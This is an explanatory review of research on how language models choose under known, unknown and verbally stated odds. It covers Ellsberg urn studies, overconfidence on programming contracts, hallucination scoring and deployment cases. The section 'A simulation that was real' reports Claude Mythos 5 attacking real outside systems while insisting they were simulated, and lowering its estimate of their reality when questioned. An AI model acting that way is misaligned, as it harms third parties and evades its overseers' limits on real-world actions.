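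One set of questions with known odds offered a choice between a sure 10, 20, 50 or 100 dollars and a gamble with a stated chance of winning between 30 and 70 per cent. The gamble's average payout was 5 to 15 per cent more or less than the sure amount. For instance, a model might choose between a sure 20 dollars and a 40 per cent chance of 55 dollars, which is worth 22 dollars on average. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble became worth more. Models that did not write out their working often hardly responded to the difference in value.

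In the urn question, each urn holds 50 balls. One has 25 red and 25 black, and the prompt leaves the other's ratio "unspecified". The model chooses an urn and wins, say, 30 dollars if a ball drawn from it is red. Tak and colleagues varied the prize, the wording and the order of the urns. Most of the models chose the urn with the known ratio nearly every time. People are much more divided. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) cites a review of 40 urn experiments in which slightly more than half of the subjects were ambiguity-averse.

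Unlike the models, a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior treated the two colours alike would have no preference between the bets, because it would value both at 15 dollars. It might pick at random or take whichever urn came first, and since the order kept changing, either habit would lead it to the counted urn about half the time. Risk aversion can't explain the models' preference, just as it can't explain Ellsberg's choices, and Qwen3-4B was close to risk-neutral anyway. A model that can distinguish a gamble worth 22 dollars from a sure 20 should also be able to identify two bets of equal value.

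The result is evidence of ambiguity aversion only if the model gave red an even chance in the unknown urn. Red was always the winning colour, so a model that put the chance of red at 45 per cent would value the unknown bet at 13.50 dollars and could choose the counted urn every time without being ambiguity-averse. The prompt also required a choice. Tak and colleagues let the models answer "Indifferent" in some of their other tests, but here a model that valued the two bets equally had to pick one, and it might always pick the same one.

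A rate near 100 per cent is also weak evidence that the preference is strong, because the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next piece of text. If a model had learned what people answer, and 55 per cent of people pick the counted urn, greedy decoding could make the model pick that urn every time.

A rate near 50 per cent is no easier to interpret, because a model choosing at random would produce it too. The version of Olmo3 that answers without written working looked ambiguity-neutral at first, but it was mostly following the order of the options. Tak and colleagues also added a pattern associated with sad text to the models' internal activity. Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3 then picked the counted urn less often, and sadness tends to affect people in the same way. But strong interventions also made Qwen3-4B less responsive to expected value in the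 known gambles, so it may have been choosing more randomly.

### Asking about both colours

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, avoided the problem with red by asking about black as well. Their main comparison used GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, which date from 2023 and 2024, so the answers are now mostly of historical interest. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other held 100 in unknown proportion. In a single reply, the model chose an urn for a 20-dollar bet on red and then an urn for a 20-dollar bet on black. Each model answered 100 times, and all 400 replies took the counted urn for both colours. (The paper calls this Question 5 in one list and Question 6 in the appendix with the prompts, but the results table goes by name.)

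If these are strict preferences, no single prior fits them, just as none fits the people who answer Ellsberg's question this way. Bini and colleagues therefore class the answers as human-like and irrational. That label is too harsh if the models were indifferent, since an indifferent chooser may take either urn each time, and the counted urn was always the first option. However, the models did not always choose the first option in other questions. In one about gains and losses with the same two-part layout, all four chose the second option at least once in every reply.

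Here too, the unanimity doesn't establish a strong preference, because a model that favours the counted urn by only three to one could give 100 identical replies. Bini and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to 0.5. This squares the odds between two possible answers, so three to one becomes nine to one. They also kept only the most likely words that together made up 90 per cent of the probability, which would remove the less likely answer.

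Researchers have hardly tested frontier models on choices between known and unknown odds, and the results for Qwen3-4B or GPT-4 are a poor guide to them. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) covers 20 frontier and open models, but it studies risky choices, not urns of unknown content. It found that the order of the options and whether the question was framed in terms of gains or losses affected conversational models but not reasoning models. A newer reasoning model might therefore answer the urn question quite differently from an older chatbot, for reasons that have little to do with ambiguity.

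### Urns without a test of ambiguity aversion

Another study gave GPT-4o 30 gambles on Ellsberg-style urns, with payoffs between 0 and 3 dollars. Helzner (2026) explains in *From Insurance to Urns* that the study measures something other than ambiguity aversion, which readers could easily miss. Eight gambles gave the exact number of balls of every colour. Twelve gave limits for some colours, such as an urn of 90 balls with exactly 30 red, at least 15 black and at least 15 yellow. The last ten gave the count for only one colour.

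GPT-4o wrote an assessment of each gamble and then chose from groups of two to four. There were 100 groups, each in three different orders and at five temperatures, for a total of 1,500 choices. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, sets out the formula behind the analysis:

chance of choosing option i = exp(α · EUᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(α · EUⱼ)

The parameter α measures how sensitive a model is to expected utility. If α is zero, the model chooses at random. As α grows, it chooses the option with the highest expected utility more often. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) puts α for GPT-4o at about 110 when the temperature is 0 and about 52 when it is 1.5. If utility runs from 0 for the worst payoff to 1 for the best, and two options differ by 0.01 in expected utility, GPT-4o would pick the better one 75 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 63 per cent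 at 1.5.

The analysis estimates the expected utilities in this formula along with α, rather than calculating them from counts of balls. It uses the wording of GPT-4o's own assessments to infer how likely GPT-4o considers each payoff. If GPT-4o avoided every urn with an unknown mixture, the analysis could account for this by giving those urns low chances of a good payoff, so α could stay high despite strong ambiguity aversion.

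Helzner's explanation is that the formula assumes a single probability for every payoff, even in the vaguest urns, so it cannot represent an agent that holds several priors at once. A proper test would need a set of probabilities, or a separate parameter for the agent's attitude to ambiguity. His estimates also pool the three groups of gambles, so if GPT-4o treats vague urns differently, α mixes the two kinds of behaviour. The same 1,500 choices might still provide an answer if an analyst checked how often GPT-4o prefers exact counts to vague ones when the average values are similar. Helzner lists an analysis by group as a priority for later work.

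### When choices and prices disagree

Even with known odds, a model's apparent attitude to risk can depend on whether it is asked to choose between gambles or to price them. An 80 per cent chance of 300 dollars and a 20 per cent chance of 1,200 dollars are both worth 240 dollars on average. In the 1970s, psychologists found that people often choose the safer gamble in such a pair but ask a higher price for the riskier one.

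A 2026 experiment looked for the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles, three formats, and each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings. Separate sessions asked for a choice, for a selling price for the safer gamble and for a selling price for the riskier one, ten times each. If c is the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and v is the share of price comparisons in which it comes out higher, the rate of disagreement is

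c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80 per cent of the time but prices it higher only 35 per cent of the time, the rate at which its choices and prices disagree is 59 per cent. In the main format, this rate averaged 48.4 per cent at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 per cent at the highest. Of those 30.7 points, 25.4 came from choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher, which is the pattern people usually show.

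Some of the disagreement between choices and prices is noise, since a model answering at random would disagree 50 per cent of the time. But the gap between c and v is the least disagreement possible, however the answers are paired, and it still averaged 27.1 per cent at the highest settings. Choices and prices rarely disagreed when one gamble was plainly better, so the models could evidently compare gambles.

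This experiment suggests that the results of ambiguity tests could depend on whether models are asked for choices or prices, though it provides no evidence about ambiguity itself. One explanation of the reversal in people is that choosing draws their attention to the probabilities, while pricing draws it to the payoffs. Ellsberg's two urns have identical payoffs and differ only in what the chooser knows about the odds. If the explanation also holds for models, asking them to choose may exaggerate their preference for the urn with known odds, and asking them for prices may hide it.

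Buying and selling prices can also differ. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to price small goods such as mugs and notebooks. Its average selling price was $5.17 and its average buying price was $7.89. People usually ask more to sell a thing than they would pay for it. A researcher who used only selling prices might conclude that the model placed little value on these goods.

The form of the question matters for people too. *What I Disbelieve* reports that only 6.4 per cent of participants showed ambiguity aversion when they rated how strongly they disbelieved statements instead of choosing bets. But these ratings measure beliefs, and someone who considers red and black equally likely may still prefer to bet on the urn whose contents are known.

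### Why a model might prefer the counted urn

Ellsberg's problem has been discussed for 65 years, usually with the report that people prefer the urn with known odds. A model may repeat that answer when given the familiar wording, without having any general attitude to unknown odds. Bini and colleagues found some indirect support for this idea in an experiment where text about human choices apparently made models' choices more like people's. They told models to decide like a rational investor, then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on how people judge gambles, which was meant to help the models avoid those habits. On questions drawn from that research, adding the summary lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points compared with the instruction alone.

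But copying published findings about people can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B doesn't reproduce other famous ones. Tak and colleagues saw little sign of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, although textbooks discuss it at least as often as Ellsberg's urns. The model's low selling prices also contradict another standard result.

Training on human feedback is another possible explanation. Bini and colleagues compared newer models with older ones on six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. The newer models gave more human-like answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs. The researchers conjecture that heavier use of human feedback made the answers about preferences more human-like, since this training rewards answers that people like. They can't test this with their data, because all twelve models had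 some training on human feedback, and the newer ones also had more training data and different designs. A better test would be to ask one model the same urn question before and after this training, which is possible when developers publish both versions.

A model may also favor known odds because it has learned to give cautious advice. When two bets have the same average value, recommending the one with known odds doesn't lower the expected payoff and is easier to justify afterwards, so it is a sensible way to break a tie. It would become harmful only if the model still recommended known odds when the unknown bet was clearly better, and neither of the two direct tests included such a choice.

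The wording might also account for some of the preference. One of Tak and colleagues' prompts labels the options "Known urn (50/50)" and "Unknown urn", which gives the model both the relevant distinction and the chance of winning with the known urn. The prompt also omits who filled the unknown urn and why its ratio is missing. A person might reasonably suspect a trick, and a model trained on people's writing might answer similarly.

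The models' written reasoning is not a reliable way to decide between these explanations. In one of Tak and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B had to choose between 20 dollars and 30 dollars. Its reasoning repeatedly mentioned the possibility that the question was a test and ended with "Indifferent" as the right answer, but its final answer was "B", the 30 dollars.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

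Letting the model pick the winning colour would rule out pessimism about red as the reason for avoiding the unknown urn. A model that puts the chance of red at 45 per cent must put black at 55, so it should bet on black from the unknown urn. Under any single prior, the better colour has a chance of at least one half, so the unknown urn is never worse than the counted one. No single prior could therefore explain a strict preference for the counted urn. The prompt should make clear that someone filled the unknown urn before the model chose, so that nobody could rig it against the chosen colour.

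A small bonus on the unknown urn would show whether a model chooses the counted urn only to break a tie. If the unknown urn pays 31 dollars and the counted urn 30, an indifferent model should switch to the unknown urn, while a model that expects the worst should not. Experimenters can also offer "indifferent" as an answer. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes a version of the problem by Einhorn and Hogarth that establishes that people are indifferent between the colours within each urn before comparing the urns.

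Retelling Ellsberg's urn problem as an unfamiliar story would help to show how much a model's preference for known odds depends on recognising the problem. Suppose one depot holds 50 parcels, 25 going north and 25 going south, and another holds 50 parcels whose destinations nobody has recorded. The model chooses a depot, a driver takes one parcel from it at random, and the model earns 30 dollars if the parcel is going north. If the preference for known odds is weaker in this version, the familiar wording was probably responsible for part of it. The story should not introduce real reasons for caution, such as a choice between an established supplier and an unknown one. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) takes a related approach to the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected value for which people will pay only a modest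 sum. It changes the structure of the decision to see whether models evaluate the game coherently or merely produce bids that look human.

Researchers could ask the model in a separate session for its probability of drawing red. An answer of 40 per cent would suggest pessimism about red, while 50 per cent would suggest another explanation. But stated probabilities don't always drive choices. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models irrelevant images before an investment decision. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but had little effect on the models' reported probabilities.

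The unknown urn should also appear on its own. *Risk, ambiguity and quantum decision theory* (2007) attributes people's ambiguity aversion to comparison with something they know more about. An experimenter could offer each urn in a separate session against a sure amount, raise that amount until the model takes it, and compare the amounts for the two urns. If the counted urn is worth more only when the urns appear together, the comparison is producing the effect.

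Limiting what the unknown urn can contain would show how much the model is willing to give up for known odds. Suppose the unknown urn has 50 balls, between 20 and 40 of them red. The urn with known odds also has 50 balls, and the experimenter varies how many are red. Drawing a red ball pays the same from either urn.

| Red balls in the counted urn | Uniform prior | Alpha-maxmin, weight 0.6 on the worst case | Maxmin | Always avoid unknown odds |
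|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Unknown urn | Counted urn | Counted urn | Counted urn |
| 25 | Unknown urn | Unknown urn | Counted urn | Counted urn |
| 19 | Unknown urn | Unknown urn | Unknown urn | Counted urn |

The number of red balls in the counted urn at which a model switches to the unknown urn measures how cautious it is, which a rate near 100 per cent for the counted urn can't do. With 29 or 25 red balls in the counted urn, reasonable decision rules disagree about which urn to pick. With 19, the unknown urn is better whatever it contains, so a model that still picks the counted urn has either misread the question or learned to avoid the word "unknown".

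## Language models when odds come from experience, words or self-assessment

An urn question either states the odds or makes it obvious that they are missing, but real tasks seldom do either. A purchasing agent may have a supplier's delivery record, a medical assistant may read that a side effect is "unlikely", and a coding agent may have to judge for itself whether it can fix a bug. In each case the agent can make a mistake in estimating the odds or in acting on its estimate.

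### Reading the odds from a record

People often choose differently when they learn about a gamble from its results than when they read a description of it, which psychologists call the description-experience gap. Typically, people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn by sampling. This is partly because a small sample can miss rare events altogether. If a gamble pays out one time in ten, about 12 per cent of people who try it 20 times will never see it pay.

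*Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, looks for a similar effect in 20 language models. The models did not try the gambles themselves. They read either the stated odds or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs generated from those odds, so the researchers speak of a description-history gap. There were three pairs of gambles:

- a 33 per cent chance of 100, or a 34 per cent chance of 96;
- an 80 per cent chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain;
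- a 10 per cent chance of 7, or a 20 per cent chance of 4.

Each pair also appeared as losses. With different histories, orders and requests for an explanation, this made 324 questions. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers also gave the gambles to 360 Americans.

The researchers compared the choices of models and people with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. The choices of three frontier reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with that chooser's at 0.86 or higher. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and only 0.14 for people, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to choose the higher average payoff.

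Replacing the stated odds with histories made little difference to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and somewhat more to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conversational models moved much further from the imaginary chooser. Most of the smaller open reasoning models did too, so a model that handles stated odds well may not handle histories well.

GPT-4.1 shows how large the change can be. The researchers fitted a two-option version of the formula Helzner sets out, using β instead of α to measure how closely choices follow value. For gains, GPT-4.1's β was 205 with stated odds and 0.01 with histories. If one gamble is better by 0.02, on a scale where the largest payoff is 1, the formula predicts that GPT-4.1 would pick it 98 per cent of the time from stated odds and 50 per cent from histories.

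The other fitted numbers are less reliable because they are based on few distinct gambles. The estimate of GPT-5.1's attitude to risk with stated odds was 0.87, which is outside its own 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35.

Mathematical training seems to account for most of the difference between the two kinds of model. The researchers also tested Olmo 3 models at several stages of training and found no systematic effect from the stage that teaches a model which of two answers people would prefer. This is some evidence against Bini and colleagues' suggestion that human feedback shapes how models choose between gambles.

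A model that changes its choice when it sees a history may be right to do so. In the first pair, the average payoffs are 33 and 32.64, so close that the worse option has the better record in nearly half of all histories, even those with 100 payoffs.

A record of past outcomes also leaves the odds partly unknown. If a gamble has paid 14 times out of 20, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its chance of paying runs from about 0.48 to 0.85. The experiment could not show whether the models were averse to this uncertainty, because both options in each pair were presented as records. Offering a record of 14 wins in 20 against a stated 70 per cent chance would be a better test. A chooser who takes the observed 70 per cent as the true chance would be indifferent, while a maxmin chooser who considers every chance in the interval possible would judge the gamble by the lowest, 0.48, and take the stated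 chance.

### Learning from one's own choices

Deciding what to try next is harder than reading a finished record. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models the Iowa Gambling Task, in which the player draws from four decks of cards for 80 rounds. Every card pays a reward, and some also carry a penalty. Two decks pay large rewards but have even larger penalties overall, while the other two pay less but are better in the long run. The player knows none of this at the start.

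GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all drew from the better decks significantly more often than 120 human players did. All except GPT-4o came close to two standard algorithms for such problems. One of them adds a bonus to decks it has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring until there is reason to stop.

The comparison with people slightly favours the models. Each prompt listed the model's earlier choices and their results, whereas the human players saw only the latest result and a running total and had to remember the rest. The Iowa task is also well known, so although Li and colleagues reworded it and changed the payoffs, a model could still have recognised the four decks with hidden penalties.

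The decks' odds are unknown at the start, and the models handled them well. But as in the ARC-AGI-3 games, exploring carried little penalty and removed most of the ambiguity.

### What is "likely" worth?

A doctor may describe a side effect as "unlikely" without giving a number or a record of past cases. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how models choose when words replace the odds, using 14 expressions from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely".

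To put a number on each expression, they offered a model two ways to win 100 dollars. One had a stated chance of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 per cent, and the other used the expression. They repeated each choice many times and looked for the stated chance at which the model took each option half the time. Suppose that out of 256 choices a model takes the stated chance 100 times when it is 65 per cent and 180 times when it is 75 per cent. Half of 256 is 128, so the expression is worth

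65 + 10 × (128 − 100)/(180 − 100) = 68.5 per cent.

Here are some of the results, in per cent, beside the values that people gave in an earlier study:

| Expression | People | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 | 82.7 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| Likely | 80 | 4.8 | 65.0 | 50.1 | 45.7 |
| Possible | 60 | 4.5 | 55.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Uncertain | 50 | 35.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
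| Unlikely | 25 | 19.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rank the expressions reliably and roughly as people do. That conclusion fits Qwen2.5-7B poorly, since it preferred an "unlikely" win to a "likely" one. The values below 5 are also odd. The lowest stated chance was 5 per cent, so GPT-5-Mini chose even a 5 per cent chance of winning over a "possible" win more often than not.

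GPT-5-Mini may interpret "possible" as almost no chance, or it may avoid any option without a numerical probability. The researchers assume the first explanation. But if a model interpreted "possible" as anything from 30 to 70 per cent and chose based on the worst case, it would switch at 30 per cent, and the researchers would record 30 per cent as its interpretation of the word.

The values given to "likely" and "unlikely" hint at such caution. If an event is likely, its opposite is unlikely, so a chooser with a single probability in mind should give the two words values that add up to roughly 100 per cent. People's values add up to 105 per cent, while the totals for the seven models range from 25 to 96, and the total for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 48. Ellsberg's subjects similarly bet as if the chances of red and black in the unknown urn added up to less than one. This isn't proof, because "unlikely"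 isn't the exact opposite of "likely" and the models may simply read both words pessimistically.

The researchers then put the words into 35 choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. They fitted prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gambles, to each model's choices. Its parameter λ measures loss aversion, so a λ of 2 means a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. The fit allowed λ to range from 0.01 to 4.

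| Model | Numbers only | Words in safer lottery, gains only | Words in safer lottery | Words in riskier lottery | Words in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.26 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 1.92 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 2.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 1.34 | 0.95 | 2.01 | 1.82 |

The estimate of how heavily Qwen2.5-7B weighs losses in the first condition with words is uninformative, because its confidence interval covers the whole permitted range from 0.01 to 4. Taken literally, it would mean the model went from ignoring losses to counting them four times over, even though the questions about losses in that condition still used numbers. Qwen2.5-32B's change from 1.21 to 2.01 is better evidence of a real shift, because its intervals are narrow and don't overlap.

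The wording may have caused some of the trouble. The researchers chose pairs of expressions whose values, after rescaling to add up to 100 per cent, were close to the original odds. For Llama 3.1 8B, a prize with a 30 per cent chance became "likely" and the other, with a 70 per cent chance, became "almost certain". Both descriptions cannot be true of a lottery that pays only one of the two prizes. The researchers also told the models not to reason, and they tested only five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in this part of the study. A model allowed to reason first might notice the contradiction.

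Whether a word like "unlikely" creates genuine ambiguity depends on what the person using it knows. Suppose a doctor calls a side effect unlikely. If she is thinking of a trial in which 3 patients in 100 had it, the odds are known and the agent only has to ask for them. If she has no figures, asking won't help and the ambiguity is genuine. The models in the experiment weren't told where the words came from, so they couldn't tell which case they faced.

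### Accepting and refusing work

An agent that takes on jobs needs to know its own odds of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in sequence. A correct program earned a dollar, an incorrect one cost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. The model gave its estimated chance of success and its decision in the same reply. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result before the next offer.

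A model with success probability p expects to earn

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1 dollars,

so to maximise average profit it should accept whenever p is above one half. The researchers made half of the contracts solvable and half not, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. Each model went through 512 such series.

All the models were overconfident. Their average estimate stayed above 50 per cent even at the ninth contract, after a series in which half the jobs had been too hard for them. Most still distinguished between the jobs better than chance, tending to give higher estimates to the programs they could write than to those they couldn't.

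Some models learned to be choosier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and its profits stayed near zero. Sonnet had not become any better at telling the jobs apart. That ability earns nothing while a model accepts every contract, but if it accepts 70 per cent of the solvable jobs and 30 per cent of the others, it makes

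0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20 dollars per contract.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their estimates. Each model fairly consistently accepted contracts when its estimated chance of success was above a certain cut-off and refused them when it was below. The cut-offs implied risk aversion, although this may partly reflect the prompt, which told models to decline any job they weren't confident about.

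A second test of rationality is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers worked out a utility function from each model's cut-offs and checked that more money always meant more utility. Let u(w) be the utility of having w dollars. At a cut-off of p, the model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

If one dollar adds utility, this equation implies that the next one does too, for any cut-off between 0 and 1, so the test was almost impossible to fail. The close fit to a cut-off is better evidence, but a model that accepted nearly everything would also fit one closely, with the cut-off near zero.

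Working longer did not reliably improve the models' estimates. In another experiment, ten models tried to fix real software bugs in up to 70 steps and estimated their chance of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

These errors concern badly estimated risk, not ambiguity. A developer can give a model a thousand programming jobs and count how many it finishes. If the model finishes half of the jobs it gave itself an 80 per cent chance of finishing, the developer can correct the estimate.

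### Marks for guessing

Overconfidence is easier to understand in light of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the chance that a guess is right, guessing earns

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

which beats the zero for "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, proves a general version. As long as some answer has any chance at all of being marked right, declining to answer is never the best policy.

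Ambiguity aversion would not help under this scoring, because even a maxmin chooser who thinks p could be as low as zero loses nothing by guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing earns 2p − 1 on average, as with the contracts, and the decision rules begin to differ. For a chooser who knows only that p is between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected score from guessing is between −0.4 and 0.4. She declines to guess if she follows maxmin and is indifferent if she averages evenly over the range.

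Kalai and colleagues reviewed the most prominent tests and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. They add that many tests use another language model to grade answers, and that these graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis built a test of factual knowledge that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of everything the model did not get right:

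wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined).

Late in 2026 this rate varied widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. When Gemini 4 Argon lacked the right answer, it almost always declined or gave a partial answer, while GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong answer about half the time.

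At least one leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had a higher rate. It answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly and scored 46 after the deductions, so it must have answered 22 per cent of all questions wrongly. That is about 69 per cent of the questions it failed to get right.

In the same figures, which model ranks higher depends on the scoring rule. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and its rate of 11 per cent imply that it was right on about 59 per cent of the questions and wrong on about 5 per cent. If only right answers count, Claude Fable 5.1 wins by 68 to 59. If each wrong answer loses a point, Gemini 4 Carbon wins by 54 to 46. A developer who counts only right answers has no reason to train a model to decline.

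Developers can change this behaviour quickly. GPT-6 Astra's 51 per cent was down from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis found that the improvement did not reduce accuracy.

The rate is only a rough measure of guessing, because it counts a firmly held false belief as a guess and a lucky guess as knowledge. The lowest rate also isn't always best. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above one half, even though it will probably be wrong fairly often. A model that answered only when certain would have a rate near zero, but it would withhold many answers that were probably right.

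### Poor estimates and poor choices

An observer often can't tell from an agent's actions alone whether it misjudged the danger or judged it correctly and took the chance anyway. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* by asking six models how risky a situation was and then what they would do. The situations involved flying a drone in uncertain wind, deciding how urgently a patient needed care, and investing money.

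The models could be unreliable in rating a situation or in choosing what to do about it. When Qwen3-Max saw the same drone situation repeatedly, its risk ratings varied by about 52 per cent of their average, but it always made the same choice for similar ratings. Grok 4 had trouble with the choice as well as the rating, and for similar ratings of how ill a patient was, it picked its most common level of urgency only 66 per cent of the time. An engineer could try to steady Qwen3-Max by averaging several ratings, but that wouldn't make Grok 4's choices consistent.

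Most of the models were consistent at both steps, and all except Grok 4 kept the same order from most cautious to boldest across the three tasks. That makes their behaviour easier to predict. However, Sun and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the risk ratings were right, and the contract experiment showed that a model can be consistently wrong.

Models can also make questionable choices when the prompt gives the exact odds. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, the prompt gave the numbers of red and blue boxes, and the player bet part of its score on the colour of the box holding the coin. The models almost always picked the more common colour. But o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 per cent of their score whether the split was nine to one or six to four, while people bet less when the odds were closer.

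Judged by average score, it was people who made the mistake. At odds of six to four, betting 95 per cent of one's score, the most the rules allowed, raises the score by 19 per cent on average. But it also carries a 40 per cent chance of losing that 95 per cent. A player seeking the best long-run growth would bet 20 per cent at six to four and 80 per cent at nine to one. Every probability in this task was known, so neither better estimates nor a rule for ambiguity would have changed what these two models did.

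## What the evidence means for deploying agents

Most of the language models picked the urn with known odds nearly every time, which is harmless when nothing suggests the other urn is better. An agent's response to unknown odds matters more when a loss is irreversible, when the agent can't learn the odds in time, or when other people can exploit that response.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 but has a small, unknown chance of a disaster that loses 1,000. On average, it is worth taking only if that chance is below about one in a thousand. To be 95 per cent confident of this from experience alone, the agent would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a disaster. If the true chance were exactly one in a thousand, the agent would have a 95 per cent chance of causing the disaster during those trials. Trial and error is therefore a poor way to learn about rare disasters, although it works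 well for slot machines.

A deployed agent may face the same danger repeatedly, so a small risk can add up to a large one. Lehman and colleagues compare this to Russian roulette. An agent that takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster a thousand times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

### A simulation that was real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept calling its environment a simulation while it took harmful actions against real organisations.

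The investigators later showed the result of each of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs after only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could read the evidence correctly but rarely did so during the task.

This resembles KataGo's false confidence, and the cause Anthropic suggests would support the worry about training on known odds. Many of the training environments are simulations, so when the models are unsure, they may lean towards concluding that they are in one, as was correct in training. A model could have learned a prior that nearly every environment is simulated, much as an agent trained on coins learns its designer's distribution of biases.

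However, Anthropic did not find a definite root cause, and training in simulations can't be the whole explanation. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning like Mythos 5's became less severe when training included more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In one such task, the model met a legitimate obstacle and was rewarded only if it accepted failure.

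The incidents don't measure the models' attitude to ambiguity. Each system was either real or not, most of the evidence pointed to the right answer, and nobody offered the models a choice between known and unknown odds. Recognising that a target might be real also had little effect on what Mythos 5 did. When investigators replayed one decision with stronger signs of a real system, the share of replies in which it acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent.

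In another replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When an investigator asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 per cent. Even an ambiguity-neutral agent should stop at a 5 per cent chance of attacking a stranger's system, if it gives the harm serious weight. A test of ambiguity attitude would have to state a 5 per cent chance of real harm in one version and give no figure in another, then compare how often the model went ahead.

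### A fleet that asked for help

Driverless cars had the opposite problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

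Waymo has confirmed the cause but given little idea of the effect on the streets. A company representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and at least once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

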